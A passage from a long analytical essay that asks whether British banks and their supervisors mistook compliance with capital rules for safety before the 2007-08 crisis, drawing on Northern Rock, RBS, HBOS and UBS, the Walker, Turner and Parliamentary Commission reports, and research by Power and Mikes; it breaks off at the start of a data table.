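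The markets closed on 9 August. Northern Rock told the FSA about its difficulties on 13 August and spent the next month looking for funding or a buyer. At 8.30pm on 13 September the BBC reported that it had asked for emergency support, and the queues began the next day, as the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* recounts. The official announcement of the loan, published by the Bank of England, included the FSA's judgment that Northern Rock was solvent, exceeded its capital requirement and had a good-quality loan book. A day into the run, the FSA (2007) repeated that the bank was solvent and called the problems at its branches and on its website "entirely logistical".

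*The Failure of Northern Rock* (Bruni and Llewellyn, 2009) reports that customers withdrew about £3bn, or 11% of the bank's retail deposits, in three days. They wanted to know whether the bank could pay them that week, and a statement about its capital didn't tell them. The run stopped only when the Chancellor promised to guarantee every deposit. The Treasury decided to nationalise the bank in February 2008 (National Audit Office, 2009). The bank had cancelled the larger dividend, worth £59m, under pressure from the FSA and the Treasury, according to *No Payout for Northern Rock Shareholders* (2007).

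Northern Rock may not have met the requirements all along. Property Week, relaying a report in *The Times*, wrote that the bank had breached capital rules six months before its collapse without telling shareholders, although it reported a capital ratio of 9.74% at the end of March 2007. Its supervisor, the FSA, was not watching closely. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* says that about eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel put the bank on the lightest regime available and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three.

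The Treasury Committee called the directors the "principal authors" of the bank's difficulties and described its business model as reckless. It also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. The approval of June 2007 came too late to have caused much of the bank's trouble. The funding model was years old by then, and the £59m dividend was never paid and was tiny next to £3bn of withdrawals. The approval is more useful as evidence of how the directors thought about capital. Nothing about their loans had changed between 28 and 29 June, but they planned to hold less capital because the requirement was lower.

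### RBS buys a bank it could not inspect

In 2007 RBS led a consortium with the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis and the Spanish bank Santander that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, after a contest with Barclays. The takeover was huge and complicated, and RBS paid for its share mostly with debt, much of it short-term. According to the FSA's report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), ABN AMRO gave RBS "two lever arch folders and a CD" in April 2007. RBS asked for more non-public information and got very little.

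The directors knew this. Fred Goodwin, the chief executive, told them in March that they did not have to do the deal and that carrying it out would be risky. They discussed it often over the following months. Before making the first offer in May, they took legal advice on whether they had considered the deal properly. Lawyers could tell them whether they had met enough times and read the right papers, but not whether the Dutch bank's trading assets were worth what its accounts said.

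The directors could not examine ABN AMRO themselves, so they took comfort from what others had done. The Dutch central bank and the FSA supervised the bank. It filed accounts with the American securities regulator and complied with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that makes American-listed companies vouch for their accounts and financial controls. Rating agencies had reported on it, and Barclays still wanted to buy it.

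These reassurances had some value, because a bank that files accounts in New York and has two supervisors is less likely to be an outright fraud. But none of them addressed whether the price was right, how ABN AMRO's assets would perform in a falling market, or how much weaker RBS would be after borrowing to buy them.

Supervision was particularly poor evidence because the rules required so little capital for trading assets. The FSA also knew little about what ABN AMRO owned. In April 2008, months after the takeover, the FSA's records described its data on ABN AMRO's structured credit (securities built from pools of loans) as "minimal". The supervisor could not have told RBS what it most needed to know, yet RBS had taken comfort from its supervision. Barclays' interest may have rested on much the same public accounts and ratings, in which case it added little evidence.

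RBS's own history probably mattered at least as much as any of this. In 2000 it had bought NatWest, a larger British bank, in another hostile takeover without a proper inspection, and nearly all the surprises afterwards were pleasant. Johnny Cameron, a senior RBS executive, told investigators that this had made the bank complacent. One former director spoke of group-think, and nobody on the board proposed calling the bid off. The investment bankers advising the board would earn most of their fee only if the deal went through.

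The FSA's review team found nothing wrong with the board's formal procedures. The directors were experienced, they discussed the right subjects, and the chairman let everybody speak. But the team concluded that the board had failed in substance, and that its decision to bid on so little information could fairly be criticised as a gamble. The team believed that a board needs real argument as well as orderly procedures, and that procedures alone may be "little more than a box-ticking affirmation" that the right structures exist.

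This finding is about how the directors governed the bank, so it does not show that they mistook regulatory compliance for safety. RBS did not need the FSA's permission for the takeover, and there was no standard for how thoroughly a bidder should inspect its target. The FSA's lawyers cited the lack of a standard as one reason not to take action against anyone. They also noted that limited inspection was typical of contested takeovers, and the directors appear to have excused themselves on the same grounds.

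The criticism depends partly on missing evidence, because minutes usually record decisions but not the arguments. The review team accepted that a full inspection might have satisfied the board and that the bid might have gone ahead anyway.

### RBS's capital, measured twice

At the end of 2007 RBS reported tier 1 capital of 7.3% of risk-weighted assets, against a minimum of 4%. Tier 1 is the better-quality part of a bank's capital, mainly shareholders' money and preference shares. RBS's total capital was 11.2% of risk-weighted assets, against a minimum of 8%. Over the previous three years its leverage, which the FSA measured as tangible assets divided by tier 1 capital, had risen from 25 to 42.

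The review team later calculated what the ratio would have been under Basel III, whose strictest measure counts only common equity (roughly, shareholders' money).

| RBS at the end of 2007, on Basel III definitions | |
|---|---|
| Shareholders' equity and outside investors' stakes in subsidiaries | £79.8bn |
| Less goodwill and other intangible assets | £52.5bn |
| Less other deductions | £11.9bn |
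| Common equity that counts | £15.4bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | £782.6bn |
| Ratio | 1.97% |

Goodwill is what a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets, and a bank cannot pay creditors with it. The older rules also subtracted goodwill, but from a total that included preference shares. The outside investors' stakes came to £39.1bn, a total increased by the money Fortis and Santander had put into their parts of ABN AMRO. That money could absorb losses in those parts but not in the rest of RBS. If the review team had excluded such stakes, the ratio would have been 0.83%. The newer rules also raised risk-weighted assets by more than a quarter, mainly because they treated trading positions more severely.

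The 1.97% figure comes from applying rules from 2010 to a balance sheet from 2007, and RBS would surely have acted differently if those rules had existed. But five large British competitors averaged 5.7% on the same definitions, so the rules don't make every bank of the time look this weak.

RBS had chosen to run with little capital. In February 2006, when it announced a plan to buy back £1bn of its shares, Goodwin told investors that "we don't like carrying more capital than we need to". RBS also relied heavily on the cheaper kinds of capital. The rules capped a bank's tier 2 capital, such as subordinated debt, at the amount of its tier 1 capital. At the end of 2006 RBS was at 91% of that limit, while its competitors averaged 69%. Some investors had already told RBS in 2005 that its capital position was aggressive or stretched.

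In early 2007, RBS made its first assessment of its own capital needs under Basel II. It used a confidence level of 96%, which means having enough capital for all but the worst year in 25. Other banks nearly always used between 99.5% and 99.9%, and Basel II's formula used 99.9%. When supervisors asked RBS to redo the calculation at 99.9%, the capital it needed on top of the formula's minimum rose from £4bn to £7.1bn.

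The FSA did not impose the higher figure, which would have been far above both competitors' requirements and RBS's own requirement under Basel I. An internal note expressed concern about having to explain "why we so massively underestimated the capital impact of the risks" under the old rules. The FSA therefore set aside a higher estimate of risk because it differed so much from the old requirement, when that difference might have led it to doubt the requirement. I can find no clearer instance of substitution in the RBS record, and the supervisor made the mistake.

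 The review team thought the decision reasonable as a temporary measure, and judged that the extra £3.1bn would not have saved the bank.

The review team found no evidence that RBS had breached the 8% minimum. It was less sure that RBS had always met the higher level of capital the FSA had set for it individually. In the first half of 2008, RBS was so close to that level that it may have met it only if some securities issued by ABN AMRO counted as capital.

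The trading book followed a similar pattern. The FSA checked RBS's value-at-risk model mainly by comparing its estimates with actual daily results, and before August 2007 those comparisons did not worry the FSA's specialists. After that, the profit or loss on some days was eight times the estimate. Until then, nobody at the FSA had looked in detail at what the trading book contained.

In April 2008 RBS announced it would raise £12bn from its shareholders. This was more than the £8bn of losses that reduced its capital that year, but investors did not believe it would cover the losses still to come. In late September, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, an FSA director described the amount RBS had to borrow overnight as "huge". From 7 October it relied on emergency loans from the Bank of England.

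### Risk staff at RBS and HBOS

Until January 2007, RBS's chief risk officer reported to the finance director. He did not sit on the executive committee or routinely attend Goodwin's morning meetings. The review team understood that Goodwin was reluctant to invite him to the meetings because the finance director already attended. His successor attended both the committee and the morning meetings and had a direct line to the chairman of the audit committee, but became a full member of the executive committee only in April 2008.

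The group's risk committee was poorly attended between 2006 and 2008, and spent most of its time approving policies and looking at past data. Strategy papers for the investment bank typically covered the risks of each initiative in a single bullet point. The FSA found no evidence that risk staff had seriously challenged those plans.

The directors knew they were not discussing risk enough but did not insist on changing that. In the board's 2005 review of its own performance, a quarter of them disagreed that it evaluated strategy satisfactorily. A year later they said they had too little say in how much risk the bank should take. In 2008 several complained to the head of internal audit about "good news" reporting and about decisions being made before they reached the board. The bank's capital ratio does not seem to have reassured these directors.

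HBOS was formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. Paul Moore, its former head of regulatory risk, told MPs in February 2009 that he had lost his job for warning the board that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS replied that the accountants KPMG had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so its finding was not fully independent, though it may still have been right. Moore later proposed reforms to protect people in his position. His account complicates the idea that compliance crowded out the judgment of risk, because his own job was close to compliance and he said he had used it to raise the alarm.

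HBOS failed mainly because of bad lending. By 1 October 2008 it was close to being unable to pay its debts as they came due, according to *The failure of HBOS plc*, the official account by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA. The regulators wrote that the bank's shortage of cash largely reflected doubts about its solvency, and that those doubts proved justified. They blamed a flawed strategy and a board that knew too little about banking.

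The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, estimated that losses in three divisions would have made HBOS insolvent no matter how well it had funded itself (*Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"*, 2013). Northern Rock's borrowers, by contrast, were repaying their loans.

The commission also called the HBOS board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose", in a passage quoted by the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance in *UK* (2013). A board can hide behind its own committees and papers without giving much thought to what a regulator requires, so the passage may not describe substitution, though it sounds like it.

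### UBS and the AAA rating

UBS stayed open. In October 2008 the Swiss government put 6bn francs into the bank, and the Swiss central bank set up a fund to take troubled assets from UBS. By then UBS had published an explanation for shareholders of how it lost almost $19bn in 2007 on positions tied to American mortgages.

Many of the losses came from "super senior" securities, the classes of bond that would be last to lose money if the underlying loans went bad. They were rated AAA, the highest rating, and UBS's risk staff used that rating to choose which price history to feed into the value-at-risk model. AAA securities had barely moved in price for five years, so the model showed very little risk even on large holdings. On some of them UBS bought protection against only the first few per cent of losses and regarded the rest as safe. For a long time it did not examine the mortgages behind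 the securities.

The low value at risk that UBS's own model produced depended on the AAA rating. If the rating agency was wrong about the mortgages, the model was wrong as well. A manager at UBS would have seen both the rating and the low value at risk, and could easily have taken them for two separate reassurances.

### Which claims the cases support

The claim about the banks' aims has the strongest evidence. Northern Rock planned its dividends around a lower requirement before it had permission to use it, and RBS came close to the limit on the cheaper kinds of capital. Marco Onado, an Italian economist whose essay Bruni and Llewellyn summarise, argues that Northern Rock's business model made the fullest possible use of regulatory arbitrage under Basel I. Some of this was an intended result of Basel II. But both banks treated the requirement as roughly the amount of capital they needed,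 and tried to hold little more.

The evidence claim fits particular decisions better than whole banks. RBS's directors took other people's supervision of ABN AMRO as a sign that it was safe to buy, and UBS relied on an outside rating instead of examining the mortgages itself. In both cases, though, the bank was relying on someone else's approval of what it was buying, not on its own compliance. At Northern Rock, the approval of the models supported a belief the directors already held, and their mistake about funding had other causes. The evidence for the claim at HBOS is weak.

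Supervisors deserve more criticism than the banks. Adair Turner wrote in his foreword to the FSA's report on RBS that officials had wrongly believed Basel II "would itself ensure a sound banking system". Partly because of this belief, they gave the safety of banks a lower priority than the fair treatment of customers.

The claim about attention has the least support, at least for the banks. In a cautious aside in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, Mayes suggests that adopting Basel II may have drawn some attention away from fundamental principles. The FSA was firmer about its own work, admitting that it had spent large resources on Basel II and on checking models while neglecting simpler questions about how much capital RBS had.

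RBS itself was not preoccupied with compliance. In 2004 it resisted the FSA unusually often and hard for a large bank, and in 2005 its supervisors feared it would fail Basel II's use test because its managers did not take the new estimates seriously enough. Relations then improved, and by late 2006 the FSA thought RBS had earned a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision in return for good controls and cooperation.

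RBS's managers focused on growth. The bank's assets grew 29-fold between 1998 and 2008, and Goodwin's bonus depended mainly on profit, earnings per share and return on equity. Borrowing can raise all three in good years. Northern Rock had grown by around 20% a year for 17 years. Ambition explains more of RBS's failure than compliance does, and ambition and bad loans explain nearly all of HBOS's. The capital rules mattered because they let these banks grow so large on so little capital, whether or not anyone in charge believed that meeting the rules made the banks safe.

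## 2009 to 2013: What the inquiries and scholars concluded

David Walker wrote that in the past "some bank boards may have seen risk oversight as a compliance function" meant to satisfy the capital rules. In this one hedged sentence, he came close to saying that directors had mistaken compliance for safety, but he named no bank and offered no minutes or interviews in support. He added that there had "probably" also been some "disclosure fatigue", a feeling among directors that they could meet much of their duty on risk by disclosing everything.

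Three paragraphs later he wrote that his discussions during the review suggested the critical failures had much less to do with conventional compliance and audit than with poor information, poor analytical tools and an inability to judge what market events meant for the bank.

These two passages are compatible, because compliance staff and auditors can do their own jobs well at a bank whose directors wrongly believe that those jobs cover the main risks. But poor tools and information would also mislead directors who took risk seriously. At UBS, a more conscientious board might still have received the same low value-at-risk figure for its mortgage securities. Walker didn't estimate how many boards had failed to ask about risk and how many had asked and received a wrong answer. Only the boards that failed to ask fit the box-ticking explanation. He also declined to rank the causes of the crisis,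 saying that this was not the purpose of his review.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Walker based his recommendations on a distinction between risks that a bank has learned to measure and risks for which the past is a poor guide. Banks had many tested techniques for the familiar risks, and he thought a board that failed to use them would breach its responsibilities. His examples of unfamiliar risks were a whole market drying up overnight or for a long period, a major acquisition, and expansion into a new product or region. The first resembles what happened at Northern Rock, and the second what happened at RBS. Such a risk can also appear well within an audit cycle, so an auditor may find last year's controls in good order shortly before the bank runs out of money.

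In many banks the audit committee dealt with both, though it already had more than enough to do with accounting standards and reports on internal controls. Walker also worried that operational, technological, compliance and reputational risks might draw attention away from what he called the fundamental ones, such as leverage, liquidity and bad loans. This is a version of the claim that compliance crowds out work on risk, but he gave it as a reason to reorganise boards, not as a finding about what directors had neglected.

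He therefore recommended that banks and life insurers in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock market, set up a board risk committee separate from the audit committee. Non-executive directors, who have no management job at the bank, would chair it and form the majority. The committee would advise on how much risk to take and on capital and liquidity, and would need to understand the circumstances in which the bank would fail. If its members could not understand a proposed product or reach a decision on it, the bank should delay or abandon it. Walker also saw merit in the committee meeting without the chief executive, because of that person's "sometimes dominating presence".

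The committee would rely on a chief risk officer with much more authority than RBS's had before 2007. Under Walker's next recommendation, this officer would be completely independent of the business units and have direct access to the committee's chairman. Walker thought the officer should also be able to veto a transaction where necessary. The bank would need the board's agreement to remove the officer, and the chairman of the board or of its pay committee would approve the officer's pay. RBS told Walker that it agreed with the safeguards on removal and pay.

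Walker did not expect procedures to be enough, because he thought boards had failed much more in their behaviour than in their organisation. He warned that "overly-specific prescription" would produce "box-ticking conformity", and relied mainly on the principle of "comply or explain", under which a company either follows a provision of the governance code or explains publicly why it hasn't. But a bank could set up the committee, appoint the officer, report that it had complied, and go on holding meetings at which nobody disagreed. When the accountants' professional body warned about relying on regulators' risk assessments, it said that relying too much on board committees could be just as dangerous, because boards might delegate too much of the discussion of risk.

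Walker's approach could still leave a bank's board and its supervisor relying on each other's judgment. He thought regulators could leave a bank room for significant new ventures if they judged its board able to handle risk well. RBS had earned its "regulatory dividend" in much the same way. This need not be dangerous if the regulator bases that judgment on how the board argued about, say, the bank's funding. If it only checks that the bank has the right committees, the board may be reassured by an assessment that contains little information.

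Walker also recommended that risk committees consider taking outside advice, particularly to find out whether their stress tests covered enough unlikely disasters. One chairman told him that part of the value of such advice was to give the committee insomnia. Walker added that a board could not hand over its concerns about risk to an adviser, however perceptive.

### Who the risk staff should answer to

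Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, and Peter Hamilton, a barrister, thought staff in Moore's old position needed more protection than Walker offered. They proposed that risk, compliance and internal audit report to a new non-executive director for "Oversight, Assurance and Ethics" instead of to executives. This director and the heads of the three departments would meet the FSA at least four times a year to review progress against an annual plan that the FSA had, in effect, approved.

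Walker replied that such suggestions "appear to be drawn from experience of very specific circumstances". He said a chief risk officer with a serious concern should take it to the chairman of the risk committee or of the board, and go to the FSA only if they failed to pay attention.

Walker's route works if the chairman listens. Moore said he had lost his job at HBOS for warning the board, so on his account the route had already failed at least once. HBOS disputed this, and one contested case is weak evidence for reorganising every bank. Under the proposal, risk staff outside the management structure might also hear about a deal only after managers had settled it, and an annual plan approved by the FSA would give directors another official approval to reassure them.

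The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) later partly agreed with Moore and Hamilton. It recommended direct access to the board for the heads of all three departments and much stronger protection of their independence. It also recommended making a named non-executive director, usually the chairman, responsible for the fair treatment of whistleblowers.

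### Turner put the system first

Adair Turner, who had reported eight months before Walker, gave boards a smaller role in causing the crisis. In the FSA's *Turner Review*, he argued that the authorities had neither analysed the risks building up across the financial system nor used any tools to offset them. He considered this "far more important to the origins of the crisis" than any specific failure in supervising individual firms. The Bank of England had done some excellent analysis, but it focused on inflation and its warnings led to no action, while the FSA focused on individual banks. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank, called the problem "underlap".

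The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) records a blunter version that Turner repeated to MPs. A non-executive director of the FSA had told him that the regulator "made a complete hash" of supervising Northern Rock, but that doing the job perfectly under the same regulatory structure would have made almost no difference to the crisis.

An invented example shows why a well-run bank might miss this kind of danger. Ten banks each own £5bn of mortgage bonds that they plan to sell in an emergency. Each correctly finds that investors usually buy more than £5bn of such bonds in a week. If all ten need cash in the same week, they will try to sell £50bn and the price will collapse. A bank could not discover this from its own records unless it also knew what the other nine were planning.

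Turner wrote that some well-run banks had suffered from events they could not influence, but that in many cases internal risk management was ineffective and boards failed to restrain excessive risks. He thought badly designed pay had contributed less to the crisis than the rules on capital, accounting and liquidity. Many top managers of firms with huge losses, including Lehman Brothers, owned large numbers of their own firm's shares and still did not seem worried. Turner suggested that dominant executives tend to believe in their own strategies. If so, some of the people who kept capital low were not knowingly gambling with other people's money.

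Turner gave some support to the complaint that compliance work was a distraction. Basel II had required "very large skilled resources" at the FSA and across all the banks, and he thought this had led supervisors to pay too little attention to trading books and liquidity. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote that the Basel rules had "arguably" made things worse by distracting leading experts. Rod Kent, the former chairman of the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley, told MPs that Basel II had meant a lot of work for his bank and all the others. His evidence shows that banks put in a lot of effort, but not that the same people would otherwise have worried about liquidity. Turner himself attributed the failure to spot these risks to the shortage of system-wide analysis.

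Walker observed that British banks in the same markets and under the same rules had "massively different outcomes", and he thought only differences in management could fully explain this. The argument is too strong, since banks in one country still lend to different borrowers and some are lucky. But it is compatible with Turner's. The build-up of risk across the system helps explain why so many banks got into trouble at once, and management quality may help explain why RBS fared so much worse than HSBC.

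The banks that coped were subject to the same capital rules as those that didn't, which makes it harder to argue that the rules made boards stop judging risk. Either some boards kept judging it, or they stopped and their banks survived anyway. Formal expertise doesn't seem to have made the difference. Turner told MPs that the top executives of HBOS and RBS had much the same financial qualifications as those of HSBC and Standard Chartered.

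He found a similar puzzle when he compared supervisors. One American agency alone kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size, where they examined individual loan files. Even after expanding its teams, the FSA planned to have only 10 to 20 people for each major British bank, with none permanently on site. Yet American banks had still failed. Spain supervised its banks more as the Americans did, and Canada more as the British did, but both had suffered less by March 2009. Spain had a severe banking crisis a few years later. The FSA thought other policies might explain the difference, such as Canada's limit on leverage and Spain's rule that banks build up reserves in good years.

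Supervisors also had a political reason to prefer checking rules to judging risk. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, told MPs that if the FSA had ordered a profitable bank to take less risk before 2007, the bank would have demanded proof that its risks would end badly. The FSA could not have supplied it, because no one can prove that a bank will fail in two years' time. A supervisor who understood this might concentrate on breaches that were easy to prove, such as a capital ratio below 8%, without believing that compliance made banks safe.

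### Official approval as a badge

Turner's remedy was more intrusive supervision. The House of Commons Treasury Committee worried that this could lead to "regulatory badging", a risk that Andrew Lilico of the consultancy Europe Economics had brought to its attention. If investors know that the FSA is questioning banks' business models and assessing their senior staff, they may stop doing this work themselves. Shareholders, bondholders, non-executive directors, auditors, rating agencies and journalists all provided some assurance about a bank. The committee had found many faults in these checks, but thought it would be "extremely dangerous" for the FSA to become the single point responsible for identifying failure.

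This was a warning about what might happen after 2009. The committee did not find that badging had occurred before the crisis. Its main concern was also investors' behaviour, whereas substitution concerns a bank's own judgment. Turner accepted that badging was possible in theory but thought it unlikely in practice. He pointed out that the FSA existed to protect creditors, so shareholders could still do badly out of a bank it supervised.

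Turner also gave MPs evidence that there might not have been much private checking to lose. In the spring of 2007 there were good reasons to think financial risk was increasing. Yet the price of insurance against a bank's default, which should rise with the danger, kept falling and reached roughly its lowest level ever in June. Creditors could also expect the government to rescue a large bank, which would have weakened their incentive to investigate even if they had thought the FSA was useless.

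The FSA's approval of senior bankers shows how people can read too much into a credential. Between December 2001 and the time of the inquiry, the FSA received about 51,700 applications for jobs that required its approval at financial firms. It investigated 616 of them closely because of adverse information and refused four, while applicants withdrew another 75. The small number of refusals doesn't by itself show that the FSA was lax, because firms may have avoided nominating anyone they expected it to reject. But the FSA mainly checked for honesty and left competence to the firms, which had insisted that they were the best judges of it.

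The committee concluded that the FSA's approval process was "little more than a tick-box formality" unless an applicant had a criminal record or some other sign of a shady past. An investor who learned that the FSA had approved a bank's chief executive could easily have assumed that the FSA thought the person was able to run a bank, but it had not tried to find out.

### The 2013 verdict

The Parliamentary Commission was much harsher than Walker. It focused mainly on how senior bankers had escaped personal responsibility, but also criticised the "three lines of defence", the usual way of dividing up risk control in a bank. Lenders and traders, who are responsible for the risks they take, are the first line. Risk and compliance staff are the second, and internal auditors are the third.

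The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that this system, which regulators had encouraged, appeared to have created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities were blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people bringing in the money. Much of the system had become "a box-ticking exercise whereby processes were followed, but judgement was absent".

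A trader might take a doubtful position, assuming that the risk staff will object if it is dangerous. The risk staff see that it is within the limit and assume that the auditors would have noticed if the limit were too high. The auditors confirm that the bank set the limit by the correct procedure and that the trader obeyed it. Everyone has followed the procedures without asking whether the position could ruin the bank.

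The Commission also accused regulators of "accepting narrow conformity to rules as evidence of prudent conduct". It said this made regulators complicit when banks outsourced responsibility for compliance to them. The Commission describes substitution much more plainly than Walker did, but here it blames the regulators.

The Commission examined more than the failures of 2007 and 2008. Parliament had set it up in 2012 after the scandal over bankers' manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and it also examined the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. It was discussing the sale of this insurance when it said that senior executives had taken "a box-ticking approach to compliance". A bank that follows the letter of the sales rules while cheating its customers may know what it is doing, so the insurance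 scandal is poor evidence that directors sincerely believed an adequate capital ratio meant their bank was safe.

Some executives may not have wanted to understand their banks' risks. Their main excuse was ignorance, but the Commission said this "was not always accidental", because executives knew that regulators would not punish them for what they could not see. Others used what the Commission called the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", arguing that no individual was to blame because everyone had been party to the decision. Such executives could find committees and procedures useful without believing that they made the bank safer.

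The government endorsed the principal findings, according to *Government responds to Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*. But the three lines of defence remained in use, and a decade later FMSB, an industry standards body, called the model "a force for good" in its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023). The same publication lists things that can go wrong and asks firms to treat the list as a source of ideas, not as a recommended "To Do" list, presumably because some would otherwise work through it item by item. If the same three lines can work well in one bank and badly in another, the fault probably lies less in how the work is divided than in whether the second and third lines can prevail when they disagree with the first.

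### Power and the audit trail

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, criticised this style of risk management before the crisis in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), which he presented to an audience of accountants that June. After the crisis, his article *The risk management of nothing* (2009) turned to enterprise risk management, the attempt to manage all of an organisation's risks within a single framework. Managers list the risks to the organisation's objectives, decide how much risk to accept (its "risk appetite") and design controls to stay within that amount. Eight to Late's review of the article, *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), compares this to a thermostat, since managers act when a measurement goes outside its limits.

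Power argued that a "logic of the audit trail" takes over. Auditors can check a control only if it leaves a record. Suppose a bank requires two signatures on every loan above £1m. An auditor can pull out a hundred files and count the signatures, but has no equivalent test of whether anyone has thought hard about what would happen if the bank's lenders lost confidence. Managers who must show that their risk management works will therefore put their effort into checks like the signatures. According to LSE's summary of Power's research, organisations focused on risks that were easy to audit and ignored those that were difficult or complex.

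The records then become proof of diligence. If a loan goes bad, a manager with a complete file can show that everyone followed the procedure, while a manager who spent the week imagining what could go wrong has little to show. Power did not think this was merely cynical. In Eight to Late's quotations from the article, he describes the ability to audit controls as "a defence against anxiety", because it lets people feel that they are working according to accepted principles. Thinking about how the bank might fail makes them more anxious, especially if it casts doubt on a business that everyone believes in.

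In a short 2008 essay in the magazine *Risk&Regulation*, Power mentioned a suggestion that staff spend 20 hours on rule-based compliance for every hour on imaginative stress tests. He said the claim needed investigation, so the figure is not a measurement. He also observed that many risk and compliance staff preferred detailed rules, even when policymakers favoured broad principles, because rules were less ambiguous. This may explain why firms can still do a great deal of box-ticking under a regulator that promotes principles and judgment.

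Finally, "embedding" risk management may leave nobody responsible for dangers that arise from the way departments or companies depend on one another. To embed it, a company writes it into job descriptions and makes particular managers responsible for particular risks. Each of the ten banks with £5bn of mortgage bonds could have a manager responsible for its bond portfolio, a limit on its size and complete records, and still have nobody whose job was to ask what the other banks would do. Power called this kind of risk management "boundary preserving", and wanted a "boundary challenging" kind that confronted the connections between departments and between companies.

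He also thought firms should stop treating risk appetite as a single number, usually an amount of capital. Sales staff and auditors want to take different amounts of risk, and he thought the argument between them was worth having. He suggested business continuity management as a model, in which specialists from different departments plan how an organisation would keep working after a disaster.

Power's account describes office life persuasively, but there is little evidence that it explains the crisis. He wrote essays and did not compare a sample of banks, and in 2008 he said himself that the question needed careful empirical research. He had made much of the argument in 2004, so he can't fairly be accused of hindsight. But pressure to keep good records exists in nearly every large organisation, so it can't explain why some banks failed and others survived. It also comes from auditors, shareholders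 and courts as well as bank regulators, so relaxing the capital rules would not remove it.

He also did not always criticise the same thing. According to *Enterprise risk management 'doesn't work'*, he and David Martin, the chief risk officer of the investment firm AllianceBernstein, argued in another paper that enterprise risk management could itself create operational risk, but they defined it as a purely quantitative way of managing risk. One of the best-known official definitions describes it only as a process by which directors, managers and staff identify and manage what might affect the organisation. A bank could follow that definition and still debate its business model at length.

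### Two banks with different uses for numbers

In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) tested some of Power's ideas. Power had described a cycle in which experts measure something, use the measurements for control, and respond to a crisis by measuring more. The history of the Basel rules fits this cycle well, since banks first had to measure credit risk, then market risk from 1996, and then operational risk such as fraud and computer failure. Mikes wanted to know whether the same cycle was inevitable inside banks. Between 2001 and 2010, she studied two banks in detail and conducted another 53 interviews with risk staff at five others.

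One of the two, which she called Fraser Bank, behaved as Power expected. Its risk staff were enthusiastic about measurement and kept extending it to new areas, even after internal crises had called their methods into question. They also combined their measurements. The usual tool for this is economic capital, an estimate of the loss that a bank would exceed only in a very bad year. It puts different kinds of risk into the same unit, so managers can compare businesses. If a trading desk makes £10m a year and needs £100m of economic capital, it earns 10%, while a mortgage business that makes £8m on £40m earns 20%. The mortgage business looks better even though it makes less money, so the staff who calculate economic capital gain a good deal of influence over which businesses grow.

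At the other bank, which she called Goethebank, risk staff were more sceptical about numbers. They measured individual risks but did not rely on a combined total. They gave senior managers scenarios of what might go wrong and their own expert opinions on emerging problems, and they tried to keep measurement out of areas they thought needed judgment.

Mikes concluded that the relentless growth of measurement depends on a bank's "calculative culture", her term for its risk staff's attitude to numbers. So the outcome that worried Power was not inevitable. Both kinds of bank had to calculate capital for their regulators, but Goethebank's staff used the calculation to start a discussion, while Fraser Bank's staff might treat it as the answer.

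Each approach had drawbacks. Fraser Bank's risk staff had distinct expertise and more independence, but contributed little to discussions of strategic dangers that nobody could measure. Goethebank's staff lacked the mystique of complicated analysis, and they deliberately blurred the boundary between themselves and the business, which helped them influence decisions. This is a problem for Walker's idea of a chief risk officer with "total independence" from the business units. Independence makes it easier to say no, but an officer who has too little contact with the business may not hear about a risk until it is too late to change the plan.

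We can't tell from the study which approach would have saved a bank in 2008. Mikes aimed to explain how the approaches developed, and she disguised the names of her two main banks, so outsiders can't easily compare their losses. Trusting numbers is also different from trusting compliance. Fraser Bank's staff trusted their own measurements, which could mislead them even if no regulator had asked for those measurements.

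### What the paperwork is good for

Power wanted banks to keep routine controls. In his 2008 essay he wrote that rule-following and imagination both mattered, and that the balance between them was critical. In *The artefacts of risk management* (2016), he accepted the argument of the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande that good checklists save lives in cockpits and operating theatres. Pilots and surgeons use them at the moment of decision, when they might forget something. A manager or an investigator may later read the same checklist, and the danger is that people start filling it in mainly for those readers. Power thought the strength of this effect was a question for empirical research, and that staff sometimes resist it.

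Documents also help people challenge someone more powerful. A junior risk analyst who tells a star trader that his position feels too large will probably lose the argument, but has a better chance when pointing to a limit signed by the board. If risk staff lacked status, as the Parliamentary Commission believed, taking away their paperwork might have left them even weaker.

Investigators need documents for the same reason. The FSA's review team could examine the decision not to impose a higher capital requirement on RBS because an official had written down the reasons. The team had much less evidence when it judged the board's discussions of ABN AMRO.

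A record is most useful when it commits someone to a claim that could turn out to be wrong. A bank could satisfy many auditors with "The committee reviewed liquidity risk in May", which will be true whatever happens to the bank. It could also satisfy them with "If the securitisation market closes, we can fund ourselves for six weeks". The second sentence takes no longer to write, but a director can question it in May and everyone else can check it in September.

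## 2009 to 2022: Testing the claim against data and rival explanations

The inquiries had examined a few failed banks closely. Economists could compare hundreds of banks, including many that survived, and ask whether those with higher capital ratios in 2006 did better over the next two years. If so, directors had some reason to take comfort from a high ratio.

Nobody could test whether banks that met the minimum did better than banks that missed it, because almost every large bank met it. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, a co-author of one of the studies, wrote in the World Bank's *Bank Capital Regulations* that many of the banks that governments rescued had appeared to comply shortly before the crisis and even during it. The studies therefore compare banks that passed comfortably with banks that passed narrowly.

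### Did higher capital ratios predict survival?

Four comparisons gave conflicting answers. In the table, the leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, so a higher figure means less borrowing.

| Banks | Outcome | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
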